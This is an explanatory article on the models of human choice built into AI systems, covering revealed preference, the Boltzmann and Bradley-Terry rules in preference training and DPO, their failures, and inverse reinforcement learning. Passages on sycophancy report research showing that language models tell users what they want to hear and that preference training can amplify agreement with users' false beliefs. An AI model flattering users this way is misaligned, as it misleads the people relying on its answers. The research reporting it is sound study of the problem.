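# Models of human behaviour in AI systems that predict or steer choices

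## What a behavioural model is and where AI systems use one

A behavioural model is the part of an AI system that predicts what a person will do in a given situation, usually by assigning a probability to each possible action. Any system that predicts, steers or learns from people's choices contains one. The model may be a one-line equation, it may be spread across the weights of a neural network, or it may be only an assumption built into a standard software library, one that the engineers who use the library may never have thought about. The system uses the model to infer from people's past behaviour what they will do next or what they want, because records of that behaviour are not enough by themselves.

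### Four uses

The simplest use of a behavioural model is to predict a choice. The social network X released the code of its feed on 19 January 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The site reported that, for each post that might appear, the code estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, sharing, blocking the author and reporting the post, and combines these probabilities into a weighted score.

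Other systems have to choose an intervention, such as an offer, a reminder or a price. Suppose a mobile phone company can afford to make a special offer to some of its customers so that they stay. The marketing researcher Eva Ascarza argued that the customers most likely to leave may be the wrong ones to target. The American Marketing Association (2019), whose award committee honoured her paper, summarises her distinction between risk, the probability that a customer will leave, and lift, the probability that the effort to keep the customer will work. A customer who has already signed with a competitor is at very high risk, but no offer will help. To find the customers worth an offer, the company needs to predict whether each customer would leave if they got the offer and whether they would leave if they didn't.

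A system can also use a behavioural model in reverse, starting from what a person did and working out which goals would explain it. Researchers call this reward inference. The results depend heavily on the designers' assumptions about people. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, mention a person who moves a robotic arm clumsily because the controls are unfamiliar. A robot whose model does not account for clumsiness infers the wrong goal. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) presents a system that infers people's motivations from their ordinary interactions, and lists a tendency to read too much into what users do among the system's limitations.

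The best-known case of reward inference is preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback or RLHF. People compare two answers from a language model and mark the better one. A second model learns to score answers in a way that accounts for these choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score highly. Some variants skip the separate scoring model, but they still need an assumption about how a person's preferences produce a choice.

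Finally, a behavioural model can stand in for people in a test. A user simulator is a program, now often a language model, that plays the user while developers train or test another system. Simulators are attractive because they are fast and cheap. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda by a large group of social and computer scientists, estimates that a simulated interview takes a few seconds and costs a few pennies.

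### What 73 choices in 100 mean

Suppose a video app offers a user a short clip and a documentary, side by side, on 100 evenings. The user picks the clip 73 times.

That number needs no justification as a record of the past. But the app's designers will also want to use it for things such as forecasting what the user will do the next evening, deciding what to put at the top of the screen, or supporting the claim that this user likes clips better. Each of these uses requires assumptions that go beyond the count.

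They have to assume that choices show what people want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. Economists express the result as a utility, a number for how much a person values an option (machine-learning researchers mostly call it a reward). If the clip has the higher utility, the user will pick it more often. How much more often depends on the choice rule, the formula that turns utilities into probabilities. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a considered judgement in its favour. The 73 evenings are direct evidence only of the disposition. A user who takes the clip when tired at eleven at night, then wishes the next morning that it had been the documentary, is disposed to choose clips despite judging them the worse choice.

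The designers also assume that the user will keep choosing in the same way. Suppose the user picked the clip on 45 of the first 50 evenings and on 28 of the last 50. The total is still 73, but 56 per cent is a better forecast for the next evening than 73 per cent, and even that may be too high if the rate is still falling.

Friends must also have little or no effect on the user's choices. If the user took some of those clips because a friend had sent them, part of the 73 is due to the friend. Changing what the app shows the friend would then change this user's choices, even if nothing on this user's screen changed. Statisticians call this interference.

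When designers apply the 73 per cent figure to anyone else, such as a new user with no history, they assume that other people choose in the same way. The same average can also come from a very different population. If 73 people out of a hundred always choose the clip and 27 never do, the app still records 73 per cent, although nobody chooses it 73 per cent of the time. Such differences between people are called heterogeneity, and they matter for language models as well as for video. Preference training usually pools many raters' verdicts into one score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that this pooling does not produce a neutral "human preference". The score depends on whose comparisons are included and how the method weighs them, so it can act as a hidden rule for trading one person's preferences off against another's.

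Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find much the same assumptions in research that tries to align an AI system with a single person's reward function. They argue that this research treats preferences as static, asocial, acontextual (the same in every setting) and complete (the person can rank any two options). Their counterexample to completeness is a choice between staying in a democracy while at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. Many people could not say that either option is better, or that the two are equally good.

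### Written down, learned or inherited

How easily anyone can examine such assumptions depends on how they got into the system. In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden studied how people choose between means of transport, and wrote into his model the assumption that consumers maximise utility. Athey (2019), in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, explains that this assumption lets economists estimate the effect of adding an option that nobody has yet been able to choose, such as an extension of the BART rail system in the San Francisco Bay Area. Critics who think that people do not maximise utility can find the assumption in the model and see what follows if they drop it.

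In 2026, X's engineers replaced hand-written rules with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, which learns from users' past behaviour which posts they will respond to. No line of the code specifies why people like posts, but the engineers still made assumptions about people. The network scores each candidate post without access to the others, which keeps scores consistent and lets the company store and reuse them. This engineering choice also assumes that the chance of someone liking a post doesn't depend on the posts around it, so an amusing post gets the same score whether it follows three others just like it or stands alone.

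The assumptions that come with a standard method are harder to notice. Hugging Face maintains a widely available library for direct preference optimisation, a variant of preference training that needs no separate scoring model. In the opening example of its documentation page, *DPO Trainer*, the programmer names a language model and a dataset of preferred and rejected answers, then starts the training, all in about half a dozen lines of code. None of those lines refers to how people judge, but the default setting applies the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which every option has a hidden strength and the stronger of two options tends to win the comparison. A programmer who copies the example therefore adopts a theory of human judgement without having to read its name. The same page lists a dozen alternatives further down, including one that allows for some of the labels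 being the wrong way round. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) hold that any algorithm that learns a person's goals from feedback has to assume some model of human preferences, "implicitly or explicitly".

Language models also learn expectations about the people who write to them, and these act as a behavioural model that goes unnoticed. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) compared these expectations with those of human annotators, some of whom read a message as addressed to another person and others as addressed to an AI. The language models' assumptions were much closer to the first reading, although people who write to an AI more often expect information and practical help. A chatbot that treats a request for facts as a request for support is using a behavioural model suited to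 conversations between people.

Such assumptions may help to explain sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. *Social Priors* (2026) cites earlier evidence that sycophancy follows from an assumption, often unstated, that the user is seeking validation. In its own results, however, a deliberately antisocial version of a language model was more inclined than the other versions to assume this, but was no more sycophantic. This suggests that sycophancy also depends on how the model is disposed to treat users who it believes want validation.

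### Where the assumptions come from

The ideas of utility and revealed preference come from economics. Their best-known support is a theorem published by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, which shows that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms of consistency, the person's choices can be described as maximising expected utility. Psychology contributed rules for choices that are partly random, and statistics contributed the Bradley-Terry model and the methods for fitting it to data. These traditions have mixed less than one might expect. Athey observes that inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that infers rewards from behaviour, resembles the way economists estimate utility functions but developed largely without reference to their work. Economists know the central formula of preference training as the binary logit.

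Psychology also supplied the best-documented objections to models that engineers still use. These models leave out people's tendency to settle for what is good enough, to fear losses more than they value equal gains, and to respond to how a choice is worded.

A behavioural model without restrictions is useless for prediction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function that explains the purchases values apples more than oranges. Another assigns a value of one to exactly that sequence of purchases. The second function fits perfectly but doesn't help predict what the person will buy on the next trip to the shop. To get a prediction, a designer has to rule out such functions in advance, which means assuming something about people.

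Convenience also keeps some models in use. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the most common model of how people compare sequences of actions remains in use because it simplifies learning and so much research already builds on it, even though a rival has fitted human judgements better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defends the Bradley-Terry model only as a useful approximation that often works well.

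Statisticians call a model misspecified when its form does not match how people behave. More data does not fix this. A thousand more evenings would pin down the 73 per cent more exactly but would not establish that the user wants what the user picks. The amount of harm depends on the mismatch. In *Human irrationality* (2021), a robot had to infer the preferences of simulated people who were irrational in various ways. The irrationality did fairly little harm when the robot had the right model of it. Far more harm came from applying the standard model, in which people choose well apart from random slips, to everyone. For instance, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they do not plan far enough ahead to consider a more distant one. Under the standard model, this counts as evidence that the distant reward is worth little. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*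 (2021) uses the example of a shopper who picks up a pack of peanuts to consider mistakes about which options a person could have chosen. Some of these mistakes were much less harmful than others, which suggests that designers who cannot avoid error might lean towards the less harmful ones.

### The wrong choice, and the right choice for the wrong reason

A behavioural model can fail by predicting the wrong choice, as when the app forecasts that the user will pick 73 clips in the next hundred evenings and the user picks 40. Designers can catch such errors fairly easily by holding back some of the data, fitting the model to the rest, and comparing its predictions with the data they held back.

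A model can also predict the right choice for the wrong reason, and this test will not reveal that. Athey gives the example of hotels, where high prices ordinarily go together with full rooms because hotels raise their prices as they fill up. A chain can therefore use its competitors' prices to estimate fairly accurately how full they are. But it would be foolish for the chain to raise its own prices by five per cent across the board and expect more guests. A model with the correct effect of price on demand will fit the ordinary data less well than one that associates high prices with full rooms, so a designer who selects models by their accuracy on held-back data will reject the correct model.

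The video app can make the same mistake. Suppose the clip was in the first position on the screen on all hundred evenings. The user may like clips, or may have no preference and take whatever comes first 73 times in 100. Either explanation leads to a forecast of 73 clips over the next hundred evenings, so it doesn't matter for the forecast which is true as long as the screen stays the same. Suppose the designers then move the documentary into first place. The count stays at about 73 if the user likes clips, but falls to about 27 if the user was choosing by position. The explanations also differ on what would serve the user, because if the user was choosing by position, the record contains no information about what they enjoy.

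If a system only forecasts behaviour, being wrong about the reasons for it can be harmless as long as conditions stay the same. But a system that intervenes, including by making recommendations, changes those conditions itself. Companies have not always distinguished between forecasting and intervening. Athey reports that, as of 2017, Facebook's tool for advertisers optimised for clicks rather than for the effect of the advertisement. Optimising for the effect would have required an estimate of what people would have done without seeing the advertisement.

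A preference inferred in one setting can help predict choices in another, as measurements of people's attitude to risk do to some extent. *AI Behavioral Science* treats an objective inferred from choices as an "as-if" description, which holds in the contexts where the choices were observed and may or may not hold elsewhere. Designers have to find out how well a given model applies in other settings, and the most direct way is an experiment. Athey's hotel could vary its prices at random. The app could swap the positions of the clip and the documentary on randomly chosen evenings, and a few dozen of these would distinguish the two explanations better than a thousand more evenings with the clip in first place.

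## The rule that turns preferences into choices

Suppose the designers of the video app have swapped the positions of the clip and the documentary often enough to be sure that the user likes the clip better. They still can't say which one the user will pick on a given evening. Someone who always took the option they liked better would pick the clip every time, but this user picked it 73 times in 100. To account for that, the designers need a choice rule, which turns preferences into the probability of each choice. One rule dominates machine learning, and it goes by different names in economics, psychology, robotics and the training of language models.

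### The Boltzmann rule

Machine-learning researchers call it Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in statistical mechanics that has the same form. If U(c) is the utility of option c, the probability of choosing c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β U(c))

The rule multiplies each option's utility by β, raises e (about 2.718) to that power, and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. If an option's outcome is uncertain, its expected utility replaces U(c).

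β represents how consistently a person acts on their preferences. If the documentary has a utility of 0 and the clip has a utility of 1, their weights at β = 1 are exp(0) = 1 and exp(1) = 2.718. The user then picks the clip with probability 2.718/3.718, or 73 per cent. At β = 3 the clip's weight rises to 20.1 while the documentary's stays at 1, so the probability rises to 95 per cent. At β = 0 the user picks at random, whatever the utilities are. As β grows without limit, the probability of picking the worse option approaches zero.

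The 73 evenings do not determine β, because the rule depends only on the product of β and the gap between the utilities. A gap of 1 at β = 1 gives the same 73 per cent as a gap of one third at β = 3. A viewer who slightly prefers clips and chooses carefully can therefore leave the same record as one who strongly prefers them and chooses carelessly. Adding the same amount to every utility also leaves the probabilities unchanged.

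Under this rule, people often make small mistakes and rarely make large ones, which is a reasonable first guess about many choices. At β = 1, a user takes the worse option about 48 times in 100 if the gap between the two options is 0.1, and less than once in 100 if the gap is 5.

### How the rule enters preference training

With only two options, a and b, and β set to 1, the rule says that a person prefers a with probability exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))), where r is the reward. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(a)) gives

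P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

This is the Bradley-Terry model. The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, and its only input here is the difference between the two rewards.

Preference training runs the formula backwards, from the raters' verdicts to the scores. For every comparison the designers compute

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

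and adjust the reward model until the average loss is as small as they can make it. If the reward model puts the preferred answer one point ahead, it gave a probability of 73 per cent to what the rater did, and the loss is 0.31. If it puts the preferred answer one point behind, it gave that verdict only 27 per cent, and the loss is 1.31. Minimising the loss means finding the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable, on the assumption that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model.

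Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model but keeps the assumption. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the derivation. Ordinary preference training looks for a language model that earns high rewards without drifting far from a reference model, usually the one it started from. The ideal solution takes the probability that the reference model gives each answer and multiplies it by exp(r/β), up to a constant. (This β sets the penalty for drifting and has nothing to do with the consistency of raters.) Solving for r gives

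r = β log(new probability / reference probability) + a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the shared term cancels. The designers can put the remaining terms into the loss above and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry assumption has remained through many changes to the method. *TLRS-DPO* (November 2026), a refinement of DPO that works on single tokens (words or pieces of words), still starts from it.

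### A near-copy of the clip

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom that picking x from a set of three options should be as probable as first narrowing the set to x and y and then picking x from those two. The Boltzmann rule satisfies this axiom, and so it also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on the other options available. At β = 1 the clip is 2.7 times as probable as the documentary, whether the screen shows two videos or two hundred.

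If the app adds a second clip that differs from the first only slightly in its title, and also has a utility of 1, the rule gives each clip 2.718/6.437, or 42 per cent, and the documentary falls from 27 per cent to about 16. With ten such clips, it would fall below 4 per cent. A real viewer is unlikely to behave this way. Someone who wants a documentary on 27 evenings in 100 would still want one on those evenings after the second clip is added, and would mostly split the other 73 evenings between the two clips.

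The error comes from assuming that the noise in each option's utility is independent. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) explains that the Boltzmann rule results if a person adds a random amount to the utility of each option, drawn independently from a particular skewed bell curve (the Gumbel distribution), and takes the option with the highest total. The random amount can stand for a mood or for one person's tastes, but a viewer in the mood for something light likes both clips more that evening. If the two clips share the same random amount, the documentary keeps its 27 per cent. Random-utility models, which are common in marketing research, let designers choose the distribution of the noise, including which options share it. But the designers then have to estimate how the noise is shared, and they usually lose the simple formula. Changing only the shape of the bell curve would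 not help, because the documentary loses some of its share whenever the noise is independent.

In preference training, the damage depends on how raters give their verdicts. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5's answers tended to be brief and GPT-4's more informative. The researchers also used GPT-4 to play the raters, with prompts that led it to choose a GPT-4 answer about 70 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on pairs of answers identified the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of test cases. When the training data had four answers per question, one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50 per cent, worse than guessing.

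Suppose 60 per cent of raters want an informative answer and don't mind which one, while 40 per cent want a brief one. If they choose among two informative answers and one brief one, each informative answer gets 30 per cent of the votes and the brief answer gets 40 per cent. A model that assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) therefore gives the brief answer the highest score.

Most preference training uses pairs, and Xu and colleagues concede that the flaw is "not pronounced" there. It returns when designers move from pairs to full rankings, at least if they use the standard extension, the Plackett-Luce model. This model treats a ranking as a series of Boltzmann choices, first of the best answer in the whole set, then of the best of the rest, and so on. Some methods fail even with pairs, including one that uses the language model's own probabilities as the scores. If the kind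 of answer that 60 per cent of people prefer has ten possible wordings and the other kind has a hundred, the trained model gives the preferred kind only 13 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, because these have more possible wordings than short ones.

Near-copies of answers can also distort the standard method of fitting scores to pairwise comparisons if raters have different tastes. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance had the highest average reward at first, but descriptions about art did after the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions. The fitted scores rank answers by their average win rate, which depends on the other answers in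 the set, and the copies changed that set. When the researchers gave less weight to answers that closely resembled others, the rewards stayed roughly the same after copies were added. They designed the example to show the problem and do not know how common near-copies are in real training data. With enough comparisons from a single rater who followed the Bradley-Terry model, copies would not distort the scores.

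### Why designers keep the rule

The rule is attractive partly because it is convenient. It has one parameter, β, or none if the designers fix its value. If every answer has its own score, and a small penalty keeps the scores from growing without limit, fitting has exactly one best solution, which standard software finds easily. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticize the rule, also note how far researchers have extended it, from physical actions to comparisons, stated goals and spoken instructions.

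There are also principled arguments for using the Boltzmann distribution. Suppose a designer knows only the average utility of what a person chooses. Many distributions over the options have that average, and the Boltzmann distribution is the one with maximum entropy. It is as spread out as the average allows, so using it adds no further assumptions. Another argument is that if finding the best option takes energy, it makes sense for a person to stop before being certain. Some models of this trade-off lead to the same formula.

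The maximum-entropy argument supports using this rule as an assumption when a designer knows very little. It does not show that people choose this way, and the support weakens once the designer knows more. A designer who knows that two clips are almost identical, or that a particular user always takes the same route to work, should use that knowledge.

Defenders can also point out that designers have some control over whether the assumption holds. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that comparisons fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected answers come from two independent sources. A company can arrange this by taking its preferred answers from a strong model and its rejected ones from a weak model. But the scores then measure how the two sources differ, which may not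 be something people care about.

### Wording, losses and small chances

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people also depart from their best option in regular ways that random slips do not explain. Suppose a shop charges 100 euros for cash and 105 by card. It can call the difference a discount for cash or a surcharge for cards, and customers may react differently although the prices are the same. Psychologists call this a framing effect. A model that assigns utilities to final prices predicts the same behaviour under both descriptions.

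People also tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Many people always turn down bets such as a coin toss that wins 110 euros or loses 100, even though it pays 5 euros on average. If a designer uses money as the utility, no value of β will reproduce this behaviour, because the Boltzmann rule gives acceptance a better than even chance at every β above zero.

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, changes the utilities to account for both patterns. A person judges each outcome x as a gain or a loss from some reference point, using a value function v that is steeper for losses. The person also replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p), typically too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones. The value of an option is the sum of w(p) × v(x) over its possible outcomes. If losses count double and the person gives each side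 of the coin its true probability, a bet that wins 110 euros or loses 100 is worth 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 200 = −45, so the person declines. Someone who treats a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 euros as if it were 5 per cent will act as though the ticket were worth 50 euros instead of 10. Calling the card price a surcharge makes the cash price the reference point, so the extra 5 euros becomes a loss.

A designer still needs a choice rule to predict how often a person will take the bet, and can replace U in the Boltzmann formula with the prospect-theory value. This corrects how the model treats losses and small probabilities, but not how it treats nearly identical options.

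Kahneman-Tversky optimisation also applies prospect theory to the training of language models. As Raheja and Pochhi describe it, raters mark single answers as good or bad, and the loss function treats the two kinds of mark asymmetrically to reflect loss aversion. These marks are easier to collect than comparisons between answers. The psychological case for the method is weaker than the practical one, because Kahneman and Tversky's best-known experiments were about gambles with stated sums of money, and it isn't obvious that a rater who reads a bad answer has suffered a loss in the same sense.

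### Errors that repeat

The Boltzmann rule treats each choice as an independent random draw. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who can walk to work by route A, B or C. B is the shortest, but the person has taken A four days in a row. If the system already knows that the person wants to get to the office quickly, the rule still predicts B for the fifth day, because it treats the four earlier choices as unrelated mistakes.

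An example without route C shows how odd this is. If the rule gives A a 27 per cent chance each morning, four A's in a row have a probability of about half a per cent, and the forecast chance of A on day five is still 27 per cent. If the person instead settled on a habit once, with a 27 per cent chance that the habit was A, then after four A's the forecast chance of A on day five is close to 100 per cent.

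Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative applies the exponential formula to whole habits. A policy, in their sense, specifies how a person acts in every situation, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect to earn over time. The Boltzmann policy distribution is

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

The system starts by assigning a higher probability to good policies than to bad ones. Each action it observes then raises the probability of the policies that would have produced that action, so the system can learn a person's regular mistakes from a short period of observation.

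They tested this on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchen layouts, the ordinary Boltzmann rule predicted players' next moves no better than chance. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate a separate set of human games, although it had used no human data in advance and had less than three minutes of each game to adapt. This is strong evidence against treating errors as independent, at least in a task full of repeated movements. The evidence that the method makes for a better partner is weaker. Artificial players trained with the policy distribution did better than those trained with the Boltzmann rule, but their partner was a program that imitated human play, not a real person. The method also requires knowing the person's goal. That goal is clear in Overcooked, but for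 someone scrolling through a video app, it is usually what the designers want to find out.

Errors repeat in preference training when many raters share a bias. If raters tend to favour answers that agree with them, adding more raters will not average out the bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this for a family of random-utility models that includes Bradley-Terry. The bias becomes part of the learned reward, and further training makes agreement with a user's false belief more common whenever such agreement is over-represented among the highest-scoring answers. In the paper's experiments, gaps in reward between answers that agreed and answers that did not were common, and they shifted the language model's behaviour in every configuration. The paper derives a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to stop agreement from rising above its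 level before this further training.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer resource-rational models, which assume that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Designers who instead tried to list every known bias and add each one to the model would probably miss some. In a resource-rational model, habits make sense as a way to avoid planning the same journey every morning. People may overestimate the chance of dramatic events because they think through only a few possibilities and prioritize the ones that would matter most. The approach helps designers guess which errors to expect, including ones that nobody has catalogued, and gives them a reason to trust a choice more if the person took longer over it. But designers have to specify how much effort thinking takes, and a wrong guess would also misspecify the model.

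### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose a viewer prefers the clip to the documentary because it is shorter, the documentary to a recorded concert because it is more informative, and the concert to the clip because it sounds better. Raheja and Pochhi say that such cycles occur in human preferences when different attributes decide different comparisons. No set of scores can represent this cycle, because the first two preferences require the clip to score higher than the concert and the third requires it to score lower. If the viewer follows each preference 73 per cent of the time and the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three videos the same score, as if the viewer had no preference among them.

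A person with stable scores who slips at random will sometimes produce a cycle, so a cycle in the data doesn't always reflect cyclic preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether such noise could explain the inconsistencies in language models' preferences. Under any model that adds independent noise of the same kind to fixed scores, if a beats b at least half the time and b beats c at least half the time, then a must beat c at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The language models broke this condition more than noise could explain in nearly every combination of model and dataset. Because the finding is about language models, it is relevant to preference training mainly where a language model replaces the human rater.

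Designers can represent cycles in preferences by giving each answer several numbers instead of one. The General Preference Model, which *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on, uses two answers' numbers to compute how strongly one beats the other. Swapping the answers always reverses the sign of the result, and the results don't have to fit a single ranking.

Nash learning, which Raheja and Pochhi also survey, offers a way to train a language model when no answer is best. It treats training as a game between two language models. The aim is a model whose answers raters would prefer at least half the time to those of any rival. For the three videos, the solution is to offer each a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. This respects all the comparisons, but the video a user gets on a given evening is random. It may also be the wrong solution if no individual rater has circular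 preferences and the circle comes from pooling raters who disagree.

### When Bradley-Terry is false

The Bradley-Terry model can fail even when preferences contain no cycle. Suppose viewers pick the clip over the documentary, the documentary over the concert, and the clip over the concert, each 73 per cent of the time. The model adds the first two gaps, of about one point each, to get a gap of two points between the clip and the concert, so it predicts that viewers will pick the clip over the concert 88 per cent of the time.

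*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general test. The test uses the log-odds of each preference, which is the logarithm of the ratio between how often it goes one way and how often the other. For 73 to 27 this is about 1. Bradley-Terry holds exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle of answers. The sum from clip to documentary to concert and back to clip is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 here, and 3 for the circular viewer.

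Pukdee and colleagues show that in such cases training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real preferences, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. In the example with the consistent order, equal numbers of each comparison lead to a fit of about 66 per cent for the clip over the documentary and 80 per cent for the clip over the concert. If nearly all the data compare the clip with the concert, the fit gets that pair right but puts the clip over the documentary at 62 per cent. If that comparison is rare, the fit puts the clip over the concert close to the false 88 per cent. The viewers' preferences are identical in all three cases, so the choice of which answers to show together, which may have been made for convenience, has changed what the system learns about them.

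A larger neural network will not solve this. Wills and colleagues prove that one part of the error shrinks as the network grows, while the part that comes from the triangles stays the same. The size of that second part for human raters has to be measured. More data may also help less than designers expect. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, reports that the amount of data needed jumps abruptly when the assumed preference model is wrong. In Guo's trials with 500 comparisons, DPO's performance fell more than that of training with a separate reward model if the reward model was large enough, and by a similar amount if it was small.

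DPO can also reverse people's preferences when their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and a language model so simple that it can only make the first answer more probable by making the second less probable. Most of the comparisons are between the first answer and the third, so training makes the first answer more probable and the second, which is the best, less probable. The average reward ends up lower than before training, even with unlimited data. Real language models are far more flexible, but they cannot represent every possible set of rewards either.

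A designer who finds that training has reversed a preference can't tell from this alone whether the fault lies in the assumption about raters or in the language model. One way to find out is to take some sets of three answers, A, B and C, and collect repeated verdicts on all three pairs in each set. If the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A sum to roughly zero, the raters are behaving as Bradley-Terry assumes, and the designer should look for the fault in the language model.

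## Inferring goals from behaviour when the assumed rule is wrong

Unlike a rater who compares two answers, a driver crossing a city makes a series of choices, and each turn determines which streets come next. The driver may take a slow street because it leads to a fast one, so a program can't learn what drivers value by scoring each turn separately. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers goals from this kind of behaviour. Like preference training, it needs an assumption about how people act on their goals, and much of the theory about wrong assumptions comes from IRL research.

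### From actions to a reward

The method starts from a record of the situations a person was in (the states) and what the person did in each (the actions). The designers then supply the dynamics (the probability that an action in one state leads to another state) and a discount rate γ, the number by which the person multiplies a reward for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. The designers also choose a behavioural model. The unknown is the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s.

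Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a popular version, maximum-entropy IRL. It applies the Boltzmann rule to the long-term value of each action, Q, instead of its immediate reward:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average V of the states that a may lead to)

P(a in state s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

V(s), the value of being in state s, is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all the actions available there.

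The program begins with a guess at the reward, usually a weighted sum of features such as travel time and hills. It works backwards from that guess to find how a person with this reward would act, then forwards to find how much of each feature that person would meet. If the real drivers' routes contain fewer hills than the predicted ones, the program lowers the weight on hills. It repeats this until the totals match. The resulting reward is also the one that makes the recorded actions most probable.

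In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes they had held back. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Engineers there fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

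A program could also imitate the drivers without inferring any goal, but an inferred reward may still apply when conditions change. In one experiment that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers trained simulated four-legged robots to walk and then disabled two of the legs. A robot trained by imitation failed completely, while one trained on an inferred reward learned to crawl.

Economists use nearly the same mathematics, which they call dynamic discrete choice. In their models a person always takes the best option, and the choices look random only because the researcher can't see everything the person sees. Computer scientists have more often treated the randomness as error. But a driver who avoids a street because of a burst water pipe may only seem to have made a mistake because the record omits the pipe. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness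 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this can happen with medical data, where a doctor's near-optimal decision looks poor because the records leave out something the doctor knew. Their method searches for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal.

### A wrong discount rate

Suppose an impatient person can choose between a reward of 4 one step away and a reward of 10 three steps away. They discount rewards by a factor of 0.5 per step. The near reward is worth 4 × 0.5 = 2 to them and the far one 10 × 0.5³ = 1.25, so they take the near one.

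The program that infers the person's goals, called a learner, observes this choice. It has the correct value for the near reward, 4, but assumes a discount rate of 0.9. If the person chose the better option at that rate, the far reward R must satisfy 0.9³ × R < 0.9 × 4, so R is less than 4.94. The true value of R is more than twice that.

The designers can't expose this error just by moving the two rewards around. This person takes the far reward whenever it is at most one step further away than the near one, and otherwise takes the near one. If the learner assumes 0.9, any value of R between 4.44 and 4.94 fits all these choices. To expose the error, the designers would also have to change the size of a reward. If they doubled the near reward to 8 and put both at the same distance, the person would still take the far reward, which no value of R below 4.94 can fit.

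A learner can still infer the wrong goal if it assumes that people choose noisily. If the person follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the gap of 0.75 between the discounted values means they take the near reward 68 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 solves 3.6 − 0.729R = 0.75 for the far reward R and gets 3.91. This is less than the near reward, so a robot that could fetch either reward for the person would bring the wrong one.

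### Goals and biases that behaviour can't separate

Even with the right behavioural model, a learner can't pin down a single reward. Take any function h that gives each state a number, and define a new reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average h of the states that a may lead to) − h(s)

The new reward, r′, adds a bonus to r for heading towards a state and subtracts it when the person leaves that state. The bonuses cancel, so someone with the reward r′ behaves exactly like someone with the reward r. If the dynamics change, for example because a bridge closes, the bonuses may no longer cancel and the two rewards can lead to different predictions.

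One way to reduce this ambiguity is to fix the reward of one option in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialised fiction in which the researchers assumed that giving up on the story has a reward of zero, so that all other rewards are measured relative to it. Another is to watch the same person in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics, which determines the reward up to a constant. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. Their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with.

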